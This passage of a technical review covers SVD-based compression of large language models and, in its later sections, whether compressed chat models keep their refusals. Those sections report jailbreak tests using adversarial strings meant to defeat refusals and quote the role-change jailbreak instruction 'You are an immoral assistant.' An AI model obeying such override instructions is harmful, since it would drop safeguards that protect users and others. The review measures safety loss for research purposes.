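The factor in front of S is the ordinary least-squares map from the shifted inputs to the original outputs. The rest is whitening and truncation as before.

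After compressing all the matrices in one transformer layer, AA-SVD can also train their factors together by gradient descent to bring the layer's output close to the original's, before moving on to the next layer. The table gives LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 with 40% of the parameters removed, before and after this training.

| What the new matrix has to match | Error minimised | Before | After |
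|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | ‖W − W'‖ | about 500,000 | 10.9 |
| Original output, from original inputs | ‖WX − W'X‖ | 13.1 | 8.35 |
| Old matrix's output, from shifted inputs | ‖WX' − W'X'‖ | 14.9 | 8.54 |
| Original output, from shifted inputs | ‖WX − W'X'‖ | 12.2 | 8.52 |

Before training, the anchored objective is the best of the four by a small margin, but training helps far more. After training, even plain truncation reaches an average accuracy of 0.45 on seven multiple-choice tests, while the other three score 0.43 or 0.44. Sinha and Fleuret's final method uses the objective in the second row, so it doesn't include the anchored formula that gives AA-SVD its name. The method adjusts every factor by gradient descent on 256 passages of text, which is a small amount of retraining, although they describe it as needing none.

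SAES-SVD mixes the last two objectives. Its target for each matrix is the output on a blend of the two sets of inputs:

$$W\big((1-\beta)X' + \beta X\big), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

In SAES-SVD, β sets how much of the accumulated error the compression tries to correct, from none at β = 0 to all of it at β = 1. The method picks β separately for each matrix so that the leading r components hold as much of the target's squared size as possible. This selects the target that is easiest to approximate, which need not be the most useful one. On LLaMA-2-7B with 20% removed, perplexity was 7.66 when the coefficient underlying β was fixed, 8.96 when it could vary freely, and 7.37 when it was restricted to between 0.25 and 0.75.

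With neither correction, the perplexity in that experiment was 9.34. Sinha and Fleuret report 8.41 for SVD-LLM on the same model at the same compression, so the baseline was weak and the benefit of correcting accumulated error is probably smaller than it looks. Odema and colleagues also found that the benefit varies by model. At 30% compression, feeding each layer its shifted inputs raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy from 53.2% to 56.5% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 63.2% to 62.7%.

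Zero Sum SVD has an optional repair step with a similar purpose. After truncation it computes the gradient g of the loss and makes the smallest change to the weights that should affect the loss as much as restoring everything it had removed:

$$\Delta W' = \frac{\langle g, W - W_r'\rangle}{\langle g, g\rangle}\,g$$

The change raises the matrix's rank, so the method truncates again. Gradients tend to have low rank, so the second truncation loses little. Five rounds on LLaMA-7B at 40% compression lowered perplexity from 11.4 to 9.45, but accuracy on the seven tests rose only from 0.41 to 0.42.

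### Whitening the outputs as well as the inputs

Ordinary whitening treats all errors in a layer's output as equally bad. Some output directions hardly affect the model's predictions, though, while small errors in others change them a lot. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *IO-SVD*, therefore whiten both sides of the matrix. They start from the KL divergence, a measure of how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities are from the original's, and approximate its increase when one matrix changes:

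$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|C^{1/2}(W - W')R^{1/2}\right\|_F^2$$

R is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the inputs, as in ordinary whitening. C is the corresponding matrix for the outputs, and it is large in the directions where an error would change the predictions most. The best W' comes from truncating the SVD of $C^{1/2}WR^{1/2}$ and then undoing both multiplications.

If W = diag(3, 2) and the inputs are equally strong in every direction, rank-1 truncation with ordinary whitening keeps the weight 3. If the predictions are twice as sensitive to errors in the second output, then $C^{1/2}$ = diag(1, 2) and the matrix to truncate is diag(3, 4), so truncation keeps the weight 2 instead.

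Computing C exactly would require every token in the vocabulary, so IO-SVD uses only the most probable ones. It then allocates ranks by removing the components with the smallest predicted effect on the loss. The table separates the effects of these two ideas, again using LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Whitening | Ranks | 20% removed | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | equal | 7.95 | 13.1 | 53.7 |
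| Inputs only | by effect on loss | 6.72 | 11.7 | 62.8 |
| Both sides | equal | 7.31 | 11.2 | 32.1 |
| Both sides | by effect on loss | 6.41 | 9.84 | 27.7 |

The choice of ranks matters more than whitening at light compression, but less at heavy compression. Unequal ranks made the model worse at 60% compression with inputs-only whitening. The KL derivation itself adds almost nothing, since OBD-LLM, another two-sided method, reached 9.90 at 40% compression with the same rank rule.

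GA-SVD also whitens both sides, but it collects its statistics from text generated by a compressed model. Each token a model generates depends on the previous ones, so an early mistake leads to text unlike anything in a calibration set of encyclopaedia articles. Tang and colleagues first compress the model with SVD-LLM and have it continue 256 prompts for up to 512 tokens each. They then run the original model over the same text and measure how far the two models' next-token probabilities differ. They compute the output-side matrix from the gradients of that difference and the input-side matrix from the activations on the generated tokens.

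The idea is sensible, but its measured effect is small. For Mistral-7B at 20% compression, GA-SVD solved 20.7% of the HumanEval programming problems. It solved 19.1% without the generation-based whitening, or about three fewer of the 164 problems, and 16.7% without the search over ranks. On school mathematics, the three versions scored between 18.1% and 18.5%.

### What the compressed models can still do

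Most of these methods have results for LLaMA-7B using the same calibration data, 256 passages from WikiText-2, so their scores are roughly comparable. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and on C4's web pages, and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, where a completely broken model scores about 0.30. None of these versions is quantised.

| Method | WikiText-2, 20% removed | C4 | Accuracy | WikiText-2, 40% removed | C4 | Accuracy |
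|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.68 | 7.34 | 0.55 | 5.68 | 7.34 | 0.55 |
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 15.8 | 0.44 | 13.1 | 49.8 | 0.37 |
| Dobi-SVD | 8.54 | 10.0 | 0.46 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 0.38 |
| SAES-SVD | 7.17 | 13.8 | 0.49 | 10.4 | 32.8 | 0.41 |
| Zero Sum SVD | 6.74 | 10.7 | 0.50 | 11.4 | 34.1 | 0.41 |
| AA-SVD | 6.89 | 12.0 | 0.50 | 8.35 | 19.0 | 0.44 |
| IO-SVD | 6.41 | 9.82 | 0.50 | 9.84 | 27.2 | 0.41 |

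At 20% compression, the best methods lose about a fifth of the original model's margin over a broken model, which is real progress over SVD-LLM's loss of more than two-fifths. AA-SVD does best at 40% compression, probably because of its layer-by-layer training. At 20%, Dobi-SVD has the worst perplexity on WikiText-2 but the second-best on C4, which is another reason not to rank methods on the text they were calibrated on.

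Perplexity can also rank methods in the opposite order to accuracy. *SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia et al., 2026) introduces a method that learns a scale for each row and column of a matrix before truncating it. The paper compares this method with SVD-LLM and ASVD on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 25% of the parameters and then fine-tuning each model on Alpaca's instructions. ASVD had the best perplexity, 13.7, followed by SVD-LLM with 18.2 and SigmaScale with 18.5. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests was 54.9% for ASVD, 55.6% for SVD-LLM and 59.7% for SigmaScale.

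Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a few given answers, so the model never has to write a correct solution. Tang and colleagues measured both choosing answers and writing solutions in newer and larger models with 20% of the parameters removed. In the table, perplexity is an average over three text collections, code is the average score on two sets of short programming problems, and maths is the score on GSM8K. All scores except perplexity are percentages.

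| Model | Version | Perplexity | Multiple choice | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | original | 13.6 | 72.3 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| | SVD-LLM | 50.4 | 45.4 | 21.9 | 14.9 |
| | GA-SVD | 37.8 | 51.7 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | original | 13.5 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 88.7 |
| | SVD-LLM | 46.0 | 43.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| | GA-SVD | 31.2 | 47.8 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | original | 10.5 | 75.6 | 89.2 | 89.0 |
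| | SVD-LLM | 22.9 | 62.8 | 34.7 | 31.2 |
| | GA-SVD | 18.3 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | original | 7.2 | 81.5 | 85.1 | 94.2 |
| | SVD-LLM | 22.9 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 55.1 |
| | GA-SVD | 18.5 | 65.9 | 60.1 | 63.0 |

The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which after compression with SVD-LLM still scores well above the 31% that guessing would give on multiple choice but solves no programming problems. With Qwen3-32B, SVD-LLM and GA-SVD are nearly tied on multiple choice, but the model compressed with GA-SVD solves twice as many mathematics problems. A study that reported only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed nearly all of that difference.

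The losses are large even though the calibration data included code and mathematics as well as WikiText. They may also understate the loss in capability for reasoning models, because GSM8K solutions take only a few steps. If a compressed model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 5-step solution 77% of the time and a 20-step solution 36% of the time. Published comparisons of these methods mostly leave out problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning.

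Factorisation alone also does not clearly beat structured pruning, which removes whole rows, columns or attention heads. With 40% of LLaMA-2-7B removed, four pruning methods averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 across five tests, compared with 0.65 for the original model. AA-SVD scored 0.52 and Zero Sum SVD 0.45. Abbasi and colleagues say that Zero Sum SVD consistently beats pruning, but at this level of compression only a version that stores some weights in 8 bits does so, while the pruned models used 16 bits.

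### Quantisation at equal memory

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves a model's size. SVD truncation has to discard three-quarters of the components of every square matrix to do the same. Dobi-SVD combines the two methods so that it can discard far fewer components.

For an m×n matrix with m at least n, each rank-1 component needs m + n numbers. Dobi-SVD stores n of the m output entries in 8 bits and packs the n input entries into the space this frees, so each component takes up the space of m 16-bit numbers. At 80% of the original memory, a 4096×4096 matrix can have a rank of 3,276, compared with 1,638 for two ordinary 16-bit factors.

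The packing saves memory but not computation. Using two factors of rank 3,276 takes 60% more multiplications than using the original matrix, and factorisation still reduces computation only below rank 2,048.

A simpler hybrid truncates the model lightly and then stores each remaining weight in 8 bits. Abbasi and colleagues compared the options for compressing LLaMA-7B to 40% of its original size. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

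| Method | Truncation only | Dobi-SVD's packing | 20% truncated, then 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM | 53.7 | 15.0 | 7.95 |
| Dobi-SVD | 46.2 | 9.95 | 8.79 |
| Zero Sum SVD | 45.2 | 9.25 | 6.73 |

The values in the last column are almost identical to the scores of SVD-LLM and Zero Sum SVD after 20% truncation at full precision (7.94 and 6.74), so nearly all the damage comes from the truncation and almost none from 8-bit storage. Accuracy shows the same pattern, with Zero Sum SVD averaging 0.51 on the seven tests as a hybrid and 0.32 with truncation alone.

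If the aim is to fit a model into less memory, quantisation is a better first choice than truncation down to about 4 bits. IO-SVD's best hybrid at this size needs a little over 5 GB and has a perplexity of 6.41, while the ordinary 4-bit LLaMA-7B in Wang and colleagues' tests took 3.9 GB and had a perplexity of 6.21. Papers on SVD methods argue that low-bit models need special software or hardware to run fast, but this does not affect how much memory they take.

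IO-SVD refines the packing by using the predicted effect on the loss to choose which rows of the factors to store in 8 bits. At 80% of the original size, this lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.76 to 5.59 but left it almost unchanged on C4 (7.61 to 7.62). The compressed model has lower perplexity than the original model on WikiText-2 (5.59 against 5.68) but higher perplexity on both other collections, so the method has evidently fitted the model to the calibration text.

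### When removing components raises accuracy

Truncation sometimes makes a model more accurate, as Sharma, Ash and Misra reported in 2023 in *The Truth is in There*. Their method, LASER, removes components from one or a few matrices in selected layers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the most striking case, GPT-J's accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from about 13% to 24%. One explanation is that the small components of some matrices add noise that obscures the right answer.

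LASER changes so few matrices that it is not really a compression method. It also selects the layer, matrix and rank by testing many combinations on labelled examples from the task, so the gain is specific to that task. A different task may need a different choice or get no benefit.

Later compression experiments found similar but much smaller gains. Abbasi and colleagues used IO-SVD on the query, key and value matrices of LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. With half of those weights removed, accuracy on science questions rose from 71.8% to 72.7%. But the calibration data came from the same set of questions, and accuracy on a second benchmark fell slightly, from 62.5% to 62.3%. In the SigmaScale experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 41.4% on a science test before compression and 43.0% after being compressed by 10% with SVD-LLM, a difference smaller than the standard error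 of about 2.2 points.

Removing the components that look harmful across the whole model clearly fails, as it did under the third rule in the Zero Sum SVD experiment. LASER's gains depend on changing very little and checking the result after each edit.

### Speed and memory

When a model generates text, a graphics processor often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. Shrinking the weights reduces only their share of that fetching. When Abbasi and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 64 sequences at once, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, the weights took up 12.6 GB and the KV cache took up 64.0 GB.

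| Version | Tokens per second | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 470 | 77.6 GB |
| IO-SVD, weights only | 483 | 70.4 GB |
| IO-SVD, with the values cached in compressed form | 1,392 | 50.3 GB |
| IO-SVD, with keys and values compressed | 2,043 | 23.1 GB |

Shrinking the weights to 5.4 GB made generation only 3% faster. Storing the low-rank intermediate values in the cache, as ASVD had done, made generation more than four times as fast.

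The speed-up comes with a loss of accuracy. Weights of 5.4 GB are about 40% of the original layers' size. At that size, IO-SVD with truncation alone averages 37% on five multiple-choice tests, where the original model averages 65% and guessing would average 35%. The hybrid with 8-bit weights averages 59%, but it keeps twice as many parameters, so its cache would be larger unless the cache also used 8 bits.

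GA-SVD measures both efficiency and capability in the same model, Mistral-7B with 40% of its parameters removed, and few people would accept the trade. Throughput on an H100 rose by 21%, from 22,931 to 27,720 tokens per second, and memory fell from 13.6 GB to 8.3 GB. But the score on school mathematics fell from 40.4% to 6.2%, and the code score fell from 40.4% to 13.1%.

Some of the larger reported speed-ups come from unequal comparisons. Abbasi and colleagues report that Zero Sum SVD made LLaMA-2-7B 5.6 times as fast on an RTX A5000 at 40% compression. But in that test the original model used 1 GB of memory for activations and the compressed models used 8 GB, which suggests that their workloads differed. The cause is clearer on an older 12 GB card, where the compressed model ran 2.3 times as fast. The original didn't fit on that card and had to keep fetching weights from the computer's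 main memory, though a 4-bit model would also have fitted.

The most extreme case comes from experiments with BASEL, a low-rank method for adapting a model to a single application. Using SVD to reduce LLaMA-2 7B to 8% of its parameters cut memory from 23.95 to 4.39 GiB and raised throughput from 261.7 to over 600 tokens per second. Without retraining, such a model would almost certainly be useless, because IO-SVD already performs close to chance with five times as many parameters. Savings of this size are realistic only for a model retrained for one narrow task, and its accuracy on that task is weak evidence of what else it can still do.

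## Whether compressed models keep their safety behaviour

It is still unclear whether SVD compression makes a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Asante and colleagues ran the broadest study of low-rank compression and safety, but they compressed base models, which have not been trained to refuse. Other researchers have tested quantised and pruned chat models, and found that a model can keep its scores on ordinary tests while refusing many fewer harmful requests.

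### Ordinary scores can miss a loss of safety

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested five compression methods on three language models. Quantising a model to 4 bits left it about as trustworthy as before, but pruning half of its weights or quantising it to 3 bits made it clearly less trustworthy. The added risk did not show up in scores on ordinary tasks.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, repeated the comparison on newer chat models with more than 40 datasets. The table gives some of their results as a percentage of the original model's score. AWQ and GPTQ are two ways of quantising weights to 4 bits, and Wanda is a pruning method that here removes half of the weights.

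| Model | Method | Knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 99.8 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 99.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda | 83.7 | 100.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda | 90.4 | 76.7 |

On Llama, the two 4-bit methods score almost the same on knowledge but differ by almost 14 points on safety. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. With only 17 cases, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and 0.5, so this result shows that performance is a poor guide to safety but not that the two are unrelated.

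The safety score also averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses fewer requests of every kind can therefore lose points for answering harmful ones and gain points for answering harmless ones. This could be how the pruned Llama kept its full safety score while its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77% to 19%.

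Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for compressed models that a developer would approve based on quality alone. He tested six small models, each quantised in several ways, and flagged any version whose quality stayed within two points of the original while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 percentage points while the quality score rose by 8.5. All nine versions still met the definition after a second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers.

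Kadadekar also reports that each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure was positively correlated in some models and negatively in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if a pairing had an 80% chance of a positive correlation in each model, all six models would show a positive correlation only about a quarter of the time.

The size of the losses probably depends on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. In the same experiments, another 4-bit format changed refusals by less than three points on every model. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B stopped refusing only 5 of 100 harmful prompts when quantised with NF4, the format QLoRA uses. AWQ and GPTQ both use calibration text, and a poor choice of text might explain some of the difference.

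Li and colleagues tested six chat models, each with two kinds of quantisation and two levels of pruning. They conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", but their results don't support this. The total number of refusals rose in 12 of the 24 compressed models, fell in six and stayed the same in six. In the NF4 version of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the model switched from refusing to answering on 5% of prompts and switched in either direction on 21%, so it must have switched from answering to refusing on 16%.

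Refusals were detected by keywords including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", which can also appear in a fully compliant answer, so some of the apparent switches between refusing and complying may be errors. Still, a compressed model can refuse as often as the original while answering some prompts that the original refused. A developer should compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt as well as counting refusals.

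### Refusal directions after pruning and quantisation

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how compression affects a chat model's refusal direction. They estimated this direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones.

Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusals in every compressed model they tested. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Quantisation hardly changed the direction, which kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. Pruning often changed it a lot, and Chhabra and Khalili argue that this is why pruned models are less safe than quantised ones.

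The table gives their results for models with half the weights pruned. They calibrated Wanda either on harmful requests paired with refusals ("safety data") or on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The attack success rates come from 100 harmful requests, sent either unchanged or with an added string of characters designed to defeat refusals.

| Model | Pruning | Similarity to original direction | Plain requests | Requests with added string |
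|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | none | – | 16% | 9% |
| | Wanda, safety data | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| | Wanda, Alpaca | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| | smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | – | 1% | 1% |
| | Wanda, safety data | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| | Wanda, Alpaca | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

These results only weakly support the explanation. Two of the pruned Llama-2 models have almost the same similarity, 0.35 and 0.34, but one answers 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. On both models, Wanda kept the direction closer to the original with Alpaca than with safety data, but the models pruned with Alpaca were less safe against the added strings.

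The similarities are also hard to compare. For each model, the researchers chose the layer and token position where the direction worked best, and pruning often changed that choice. A low similarity may therefore partly reflect that the two directions came from different places in the model. The pruned model with the highest similarity, 0.90, was the only one that kept the same layer and position.

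Kadadekar's results support the same conclusion. In every quantised model he examined, the refusal direction kept a similarity above 0.97 to the original, even in models that had lost most of their refusals. A model can evidently keep the direction but fail to activate it in response to a harmful request.

### The low-rank experiments

Asante and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2 13B Base with plain SVD, FWSVD (which weights the matrix by its effect on a task's loss) and BASEL. They compressed Qwen-2.5 7B with only plain SVD. They set the amount of compression with k, the share of the sum of singular values they kept. They describe k = 50% as compressing the model "to half", but the share of parameters kept can be quite different.

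Suppose the singular values of a square matrix fall in a straight line to zero. Keeping a fraction x of the components then keeps 2x − x² of their sum, and the two factors take up 2x of the original storage:

| k | Components kept | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 10% |
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 67% |

On this estimate, k = 70% is light compression and k = 50% is heavy, though real matrices will differ. The paper gives no perplexity or general accuracy for the compressed models, so it is hard to tell a less safe model from one that has stopped working.

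The table gives the main results for the 13B model, in per cent.

| Measure | Original | SVD, k = 70% | SVD, k = 50% | FWSVD, k = 50% | BASEL, k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leaked | 3.99 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Personal data leaked from the conversation | 5.67 | 47.25 | 56.58 | 49.17 | 42.42 |
| Accuracy on ethical questions, no examples | 52.92 | 41.87 | 12.84 | 13.70 | 13.47 |
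| Accuracy on ethical questions, with examples | 63.11 | 64.77 | 56.71 | 51.02 | 59.41 |

Asante and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that low-rank compression protects training data and generally improves robustness, but weakens the protection of personal data in conversations and makes models less ethical and less fair. Each of these conclusions needs some qualification.

### Email addresses from the training data

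To measure leakage of training data, the researchers used the Enron emails, a public collection of more than 600,000 messages that often appears in training sets. They gave the model up to 200 tokens of the text before an email address and checked whether it produced the address. The leakage rate is the average of how often the model correctly produced the whole address, the part before the @ sign, and the part after it. The original model's leakage rate was 3.99%, but it produced the whole address only 1.49% of the time.

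That baseline seems to belong to a different model. Elsewhere in the paper, the plain 13B model leaks 1.91% with the same amount of context, while a version fine-tuned on mathematics leaks 3.99%. The component scores also match the fine-tuned version, and the 7B baseline likewise matches its own fine-tuned version. Either the researchers mislabelled the row or they compressed a model already fine-tuned on mathematics. Leakage falls sharply from either baseline, but the fall from 1.91% is about half as large.

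Asante and colleagues attribute the fall in leakage to reduced capacity, since a model with fewer directions can store less detail. This is plausible, but their uncompressed models give it mixed support. The plain 7B model leaked slightly more than the plain 13B model (2.12% against 1.91%), while the fine-tuned 7B model leaked less than the fine-tuned 13B model.

A damaged model would also leak less private data, because it could no longer reproduce long or unusual strings of any kind. A fair test would compare how much private data the compressed model has lost with how many equally rare but harmless facts it has lost. If both disappear at the same rate, the model leaks less only because it remembers less overall.

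On Qwen-2.5 7B, leakage fell from 0.44% to zero at k = 50%, and refusals to give an address fell from 5.29% to 0.09%. This is the closest the study comes to showing that SVD removes refusals, but the original model rarely refused.

### Personal data from the conversation

In the second privacy test, the researchers put personal details such as a phone number or social security number in the prompt, then asked the model for them. One version of the prompt had no examples, the "protected" version included examples of a model declining to share such details, and the "attack" version included examples of a model sharing them.

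Asante and colleagues say that leakage rose because compression disrupts the safety mechanisms that make a model refuse. The refusal rates make this explanation unlikely. In the table, "neither" is 100% minus the refusal and leak rates.

| Model | No examples: refused | Leaked | Neither | Protected: refused | Leaked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 13B | 2.4 | 5.7 | 91.9 | 49.3 | 3.3 | 47.3 |
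| SVD, k = 70% | 0.0 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 49.0 | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| SVD, k = 50% | 0.1 | 56.6 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| FWSVD, k = 50% | 0.1 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 27.4 | 25.1 | 47.5 |
| BASEL, k = 50% | 0.3 | 42.4 | 57.3 | 2.3 | 27.3 | 70.4 |

Without examples, the original model refused 2.4% of the time, so lost refusals could explain at most 2.4 points of a 51-point rise in leakage. Nearly all of the rise came from prompts where the original had neither refused nor given the details. The original model probably wrote something irrelevant, as base models often do when asked a question, while the compressed models copied the answer from the prompt.

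The pattern was the same with the protected prompts, where SVD at k = 70% barely changed the refusal rate but raised leakage from 3% to 24%. The model compressed with BASEL lost nearly all of its refusals, but those refusals were imitations of examples in the prompt, and a model can lose that ability without losing any safety training.

An uncompressed model can also score well on this test without any safeguards. The 7B base model leaked nothing when given no examples, even though it refused only 0.4% of the time.

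With attack prompts, the original model leaked 33.5% and the compressed models leaked between 29.5% and 34.3%, so compression made little difference. These figures may contain errors, because FWSVD and SVD at k = 50% have the same results to two decimal places, and in three rows the refusal rate is exactly two-thirds of the rate for protected prompts.

Plain truncation usually leaves a model unable to write a sentence, and such a model could hardly copy personal details correctly 57% of the time. The results therefore suggest that these models were less damaged than that. Some retraining after compression would explain the difference, and would fit with the baseline having been fine-tuned on mathematics. If the models were retrained, truncation may not be responsible for all of the changes.

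### Ethical questions

In the ethics test, the model reads a one- or two-sentence description of an action and judges whether the action is wrong. The table gives the percentage accuracy at every level of compression.

| Method | No examples: k = 70% | 50% | 30% | With examples: k = 70% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 41.9 | 12.8 | 5.0 | 64.8 | 56.7 | 53.4 |
| FWSVD | 37.8 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 77.2 | 51.0 | 41.9 |
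| BASEL | 38.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 17.9 |

Without examples, the original model scored 52.9%, about what guessing between two answers would give. It therefore showed almost no ethical judgement for compression to reduce.

The compressed models' scores are too low to reflect bad judgement. If a model really got 95% of these questions wrong, reversing its answers would make it 95% accurate. More likely, the model often gave no usable answer and the scoring counted this as an error. The results with examples fit this explanation, because examples show the model how to answer. With them, the score for SVD at k = 30% rises from 5% to 53%, again close to guessing.

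This conflicts with the paper's description of its scoring, in which accuracy covers only the scenarios where the model gave a definite answer. If that description is accurate, the low scores might come from a small and unusual set of answered questions, and would still be weak evidence about the model's ethics. The number of answered questions would show whether this is the case.

With examples, the original model scored 63.1%. Two of the compressed models did better, and one of them, FWSVD at k = 70%, scored 77.2%, although the paper says that compressed models did worse both with and without examples. Such a large improvement from discarding components suggests that the test is sensitive to something other than ethical judgement, such as how the model responds to the particular examples.

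### Robustness to altered inputs

Asante and colleagues measured robustness by altering sentences in ways that mostly preserve their meaning but tend to mislead models. They used three classification tasks: SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), QQP (classifying pairs of questions) and MNLI (classifying pairs of sentences). The table gives the fall in accuracy from normal to altered inputs, in percentage points.

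| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 13B | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| 13B fine-tuned on mathematics | 25.8 | 6.8 | 24.6 |
| SVD, k = 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| SVD, k = 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| SVD, k = 30% | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| FWSVD, k = 70% | 15.4 | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| FWSVD, k = 50% | 30.2 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| FWSVD, k = 30% | 5.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| BASEL, k = 70% | 3.5 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
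| BASEL, k = 50% | 13.5 | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| BASEL, k = 30% | −0.6 | 2.0 | 17.7 |

A smaller fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean a more robust model. If a model scores 90% on normal sentences and 70% on altered ones, its accuracy falls by 20 points. A model that guesses scores 50% on both, so its accuracy doesn't fall. The paper's tables give only the falls for the compressed models, not their accuracy on normal inputs.

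Several results look as if the compressed models were guessing. Three of them did slightly better on altered inputs on one task, which is hard to explain except by chance. For Qwen-2.5 7B at k = 50%, altering the inputs lowered scores by 0.015 points on SST-2 and 0.020 on QQP, compared with 21.9 and 63.4 for the original model. A working model would be very unlikely to score so similarly on altered and unaltered inputs.

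The results also depend on the baseline. Compared with the plain 13B model, all nine compressed models look more robust on QQP and six look less robust on MNLI. Compared with the model fine-tuned on mathematics, five look more robust on QQP and eight on MNLI.

The paper's theoretical explanation uses the condition number of a matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Earlier work links lower condition numbers to greater robustness. Truncation replaces the smallest singular values with zeros, so it lowers the condition number only if one ignores those zeros.

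The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) shows how truncation can improve the condition number while losing information. Its singular values are 6.71 and 2.24, so its condition number is 3. Truncating it to rank 1 leaves one nonzero singular value, so the condition number, computed over nonzero singular values, becomes 1, the best possible. But the truncated matrix maps (1, −1) and every multiple of it to (0, 0). It is robust to input changes in that direction because they no longer affect its output, even when they should.

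Asante and colleagues also estimated which parts of the uncompressed models are most sensitive to altered inputs. The token embeddings came first in all eight models they ranked, and the down-projection was always among the top four. They suggest that compression methods could treat such layers more carefully. SVD methods usually don't compress the embeddings anyway. Elluru and colleagues' pruning test on a vision-language model is also a reason for caution, because sparing the components that looked most important to refusals did not help.

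### Fairness between groups

In the fairness test, the model used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers compared its predictions across groups defined by race, sex and age. The parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a high income. For the odds gap, the researchers calculated this difference separately for people who did and did not earn more than $50,000, and took the larger value.

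| Model | Parity gap (%) | Odds gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 13B | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Original 7B | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| SVD, k = 70% | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| SVD, k = 50% | 2.17 | 2.78 |
| SVD, k = 30% | 3.50 | 8.61 |
| FWSVD, k = 50% | 0.02 | 16.67 |
| FWSVD, k = 30% | 3.17 | 4.28 |
| BASEL, k = 50% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| BASEL, k = 30% | 8.33 | 18.72 |

Compression increased the gaps in most cases, but the original model's gaps are suspiciously small. High incomes are more common in some groups than in others, so an accurate model would normally have a parity gap well above 0.01%. A model that predicts the same income for everyone has gaps of zero, and the original may have given nearly everyone the same prediction. The compressed models would then look less fair only because their answers varied more.

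The gaps also do not grow steadily with compression. FWSVD's odds gap fell from 16.67% to 4.28% when k went from 50% to 30%, and SVD's fell between k = 70% and k = 50%. The 16.67% gap is one-sixth, which one person in a group of six would produce, so it may be based on very few people. Judging how much of this is real would require knowing the accuracy of the predictions and the size of each group.

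### Fine-tuning on mathematics and code

The study's clearest evidence about refusals comes from uncompressed chat models. Asante and colleagues fine-tuned the LLaMA-2 chat models on mathematics or code and repeated the Enron test. The original 7B model refused to give an address 77% of the time. This fell to 34% after training on mathematics and 59% after training on code. The 13B model's refusal rate fell from 58% to 36% after mathematics and 46% after code. The models leaked real addresses less than 1% of the time in every case, so when they stopped refusing, they mostly gave wrong addresses.

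They also repeated the ethics test with five jailbreak instructions, such as "You are an immoral assistant." The table gives the percentage of wrong actions that the model called "not wrong".

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 10.2 | 91.8 | 32.2 |
| 13B Base | 22.3 | 31.1 | 42.2 |
| 7B Chat | 45.1 | 99.4 | 89.9 |
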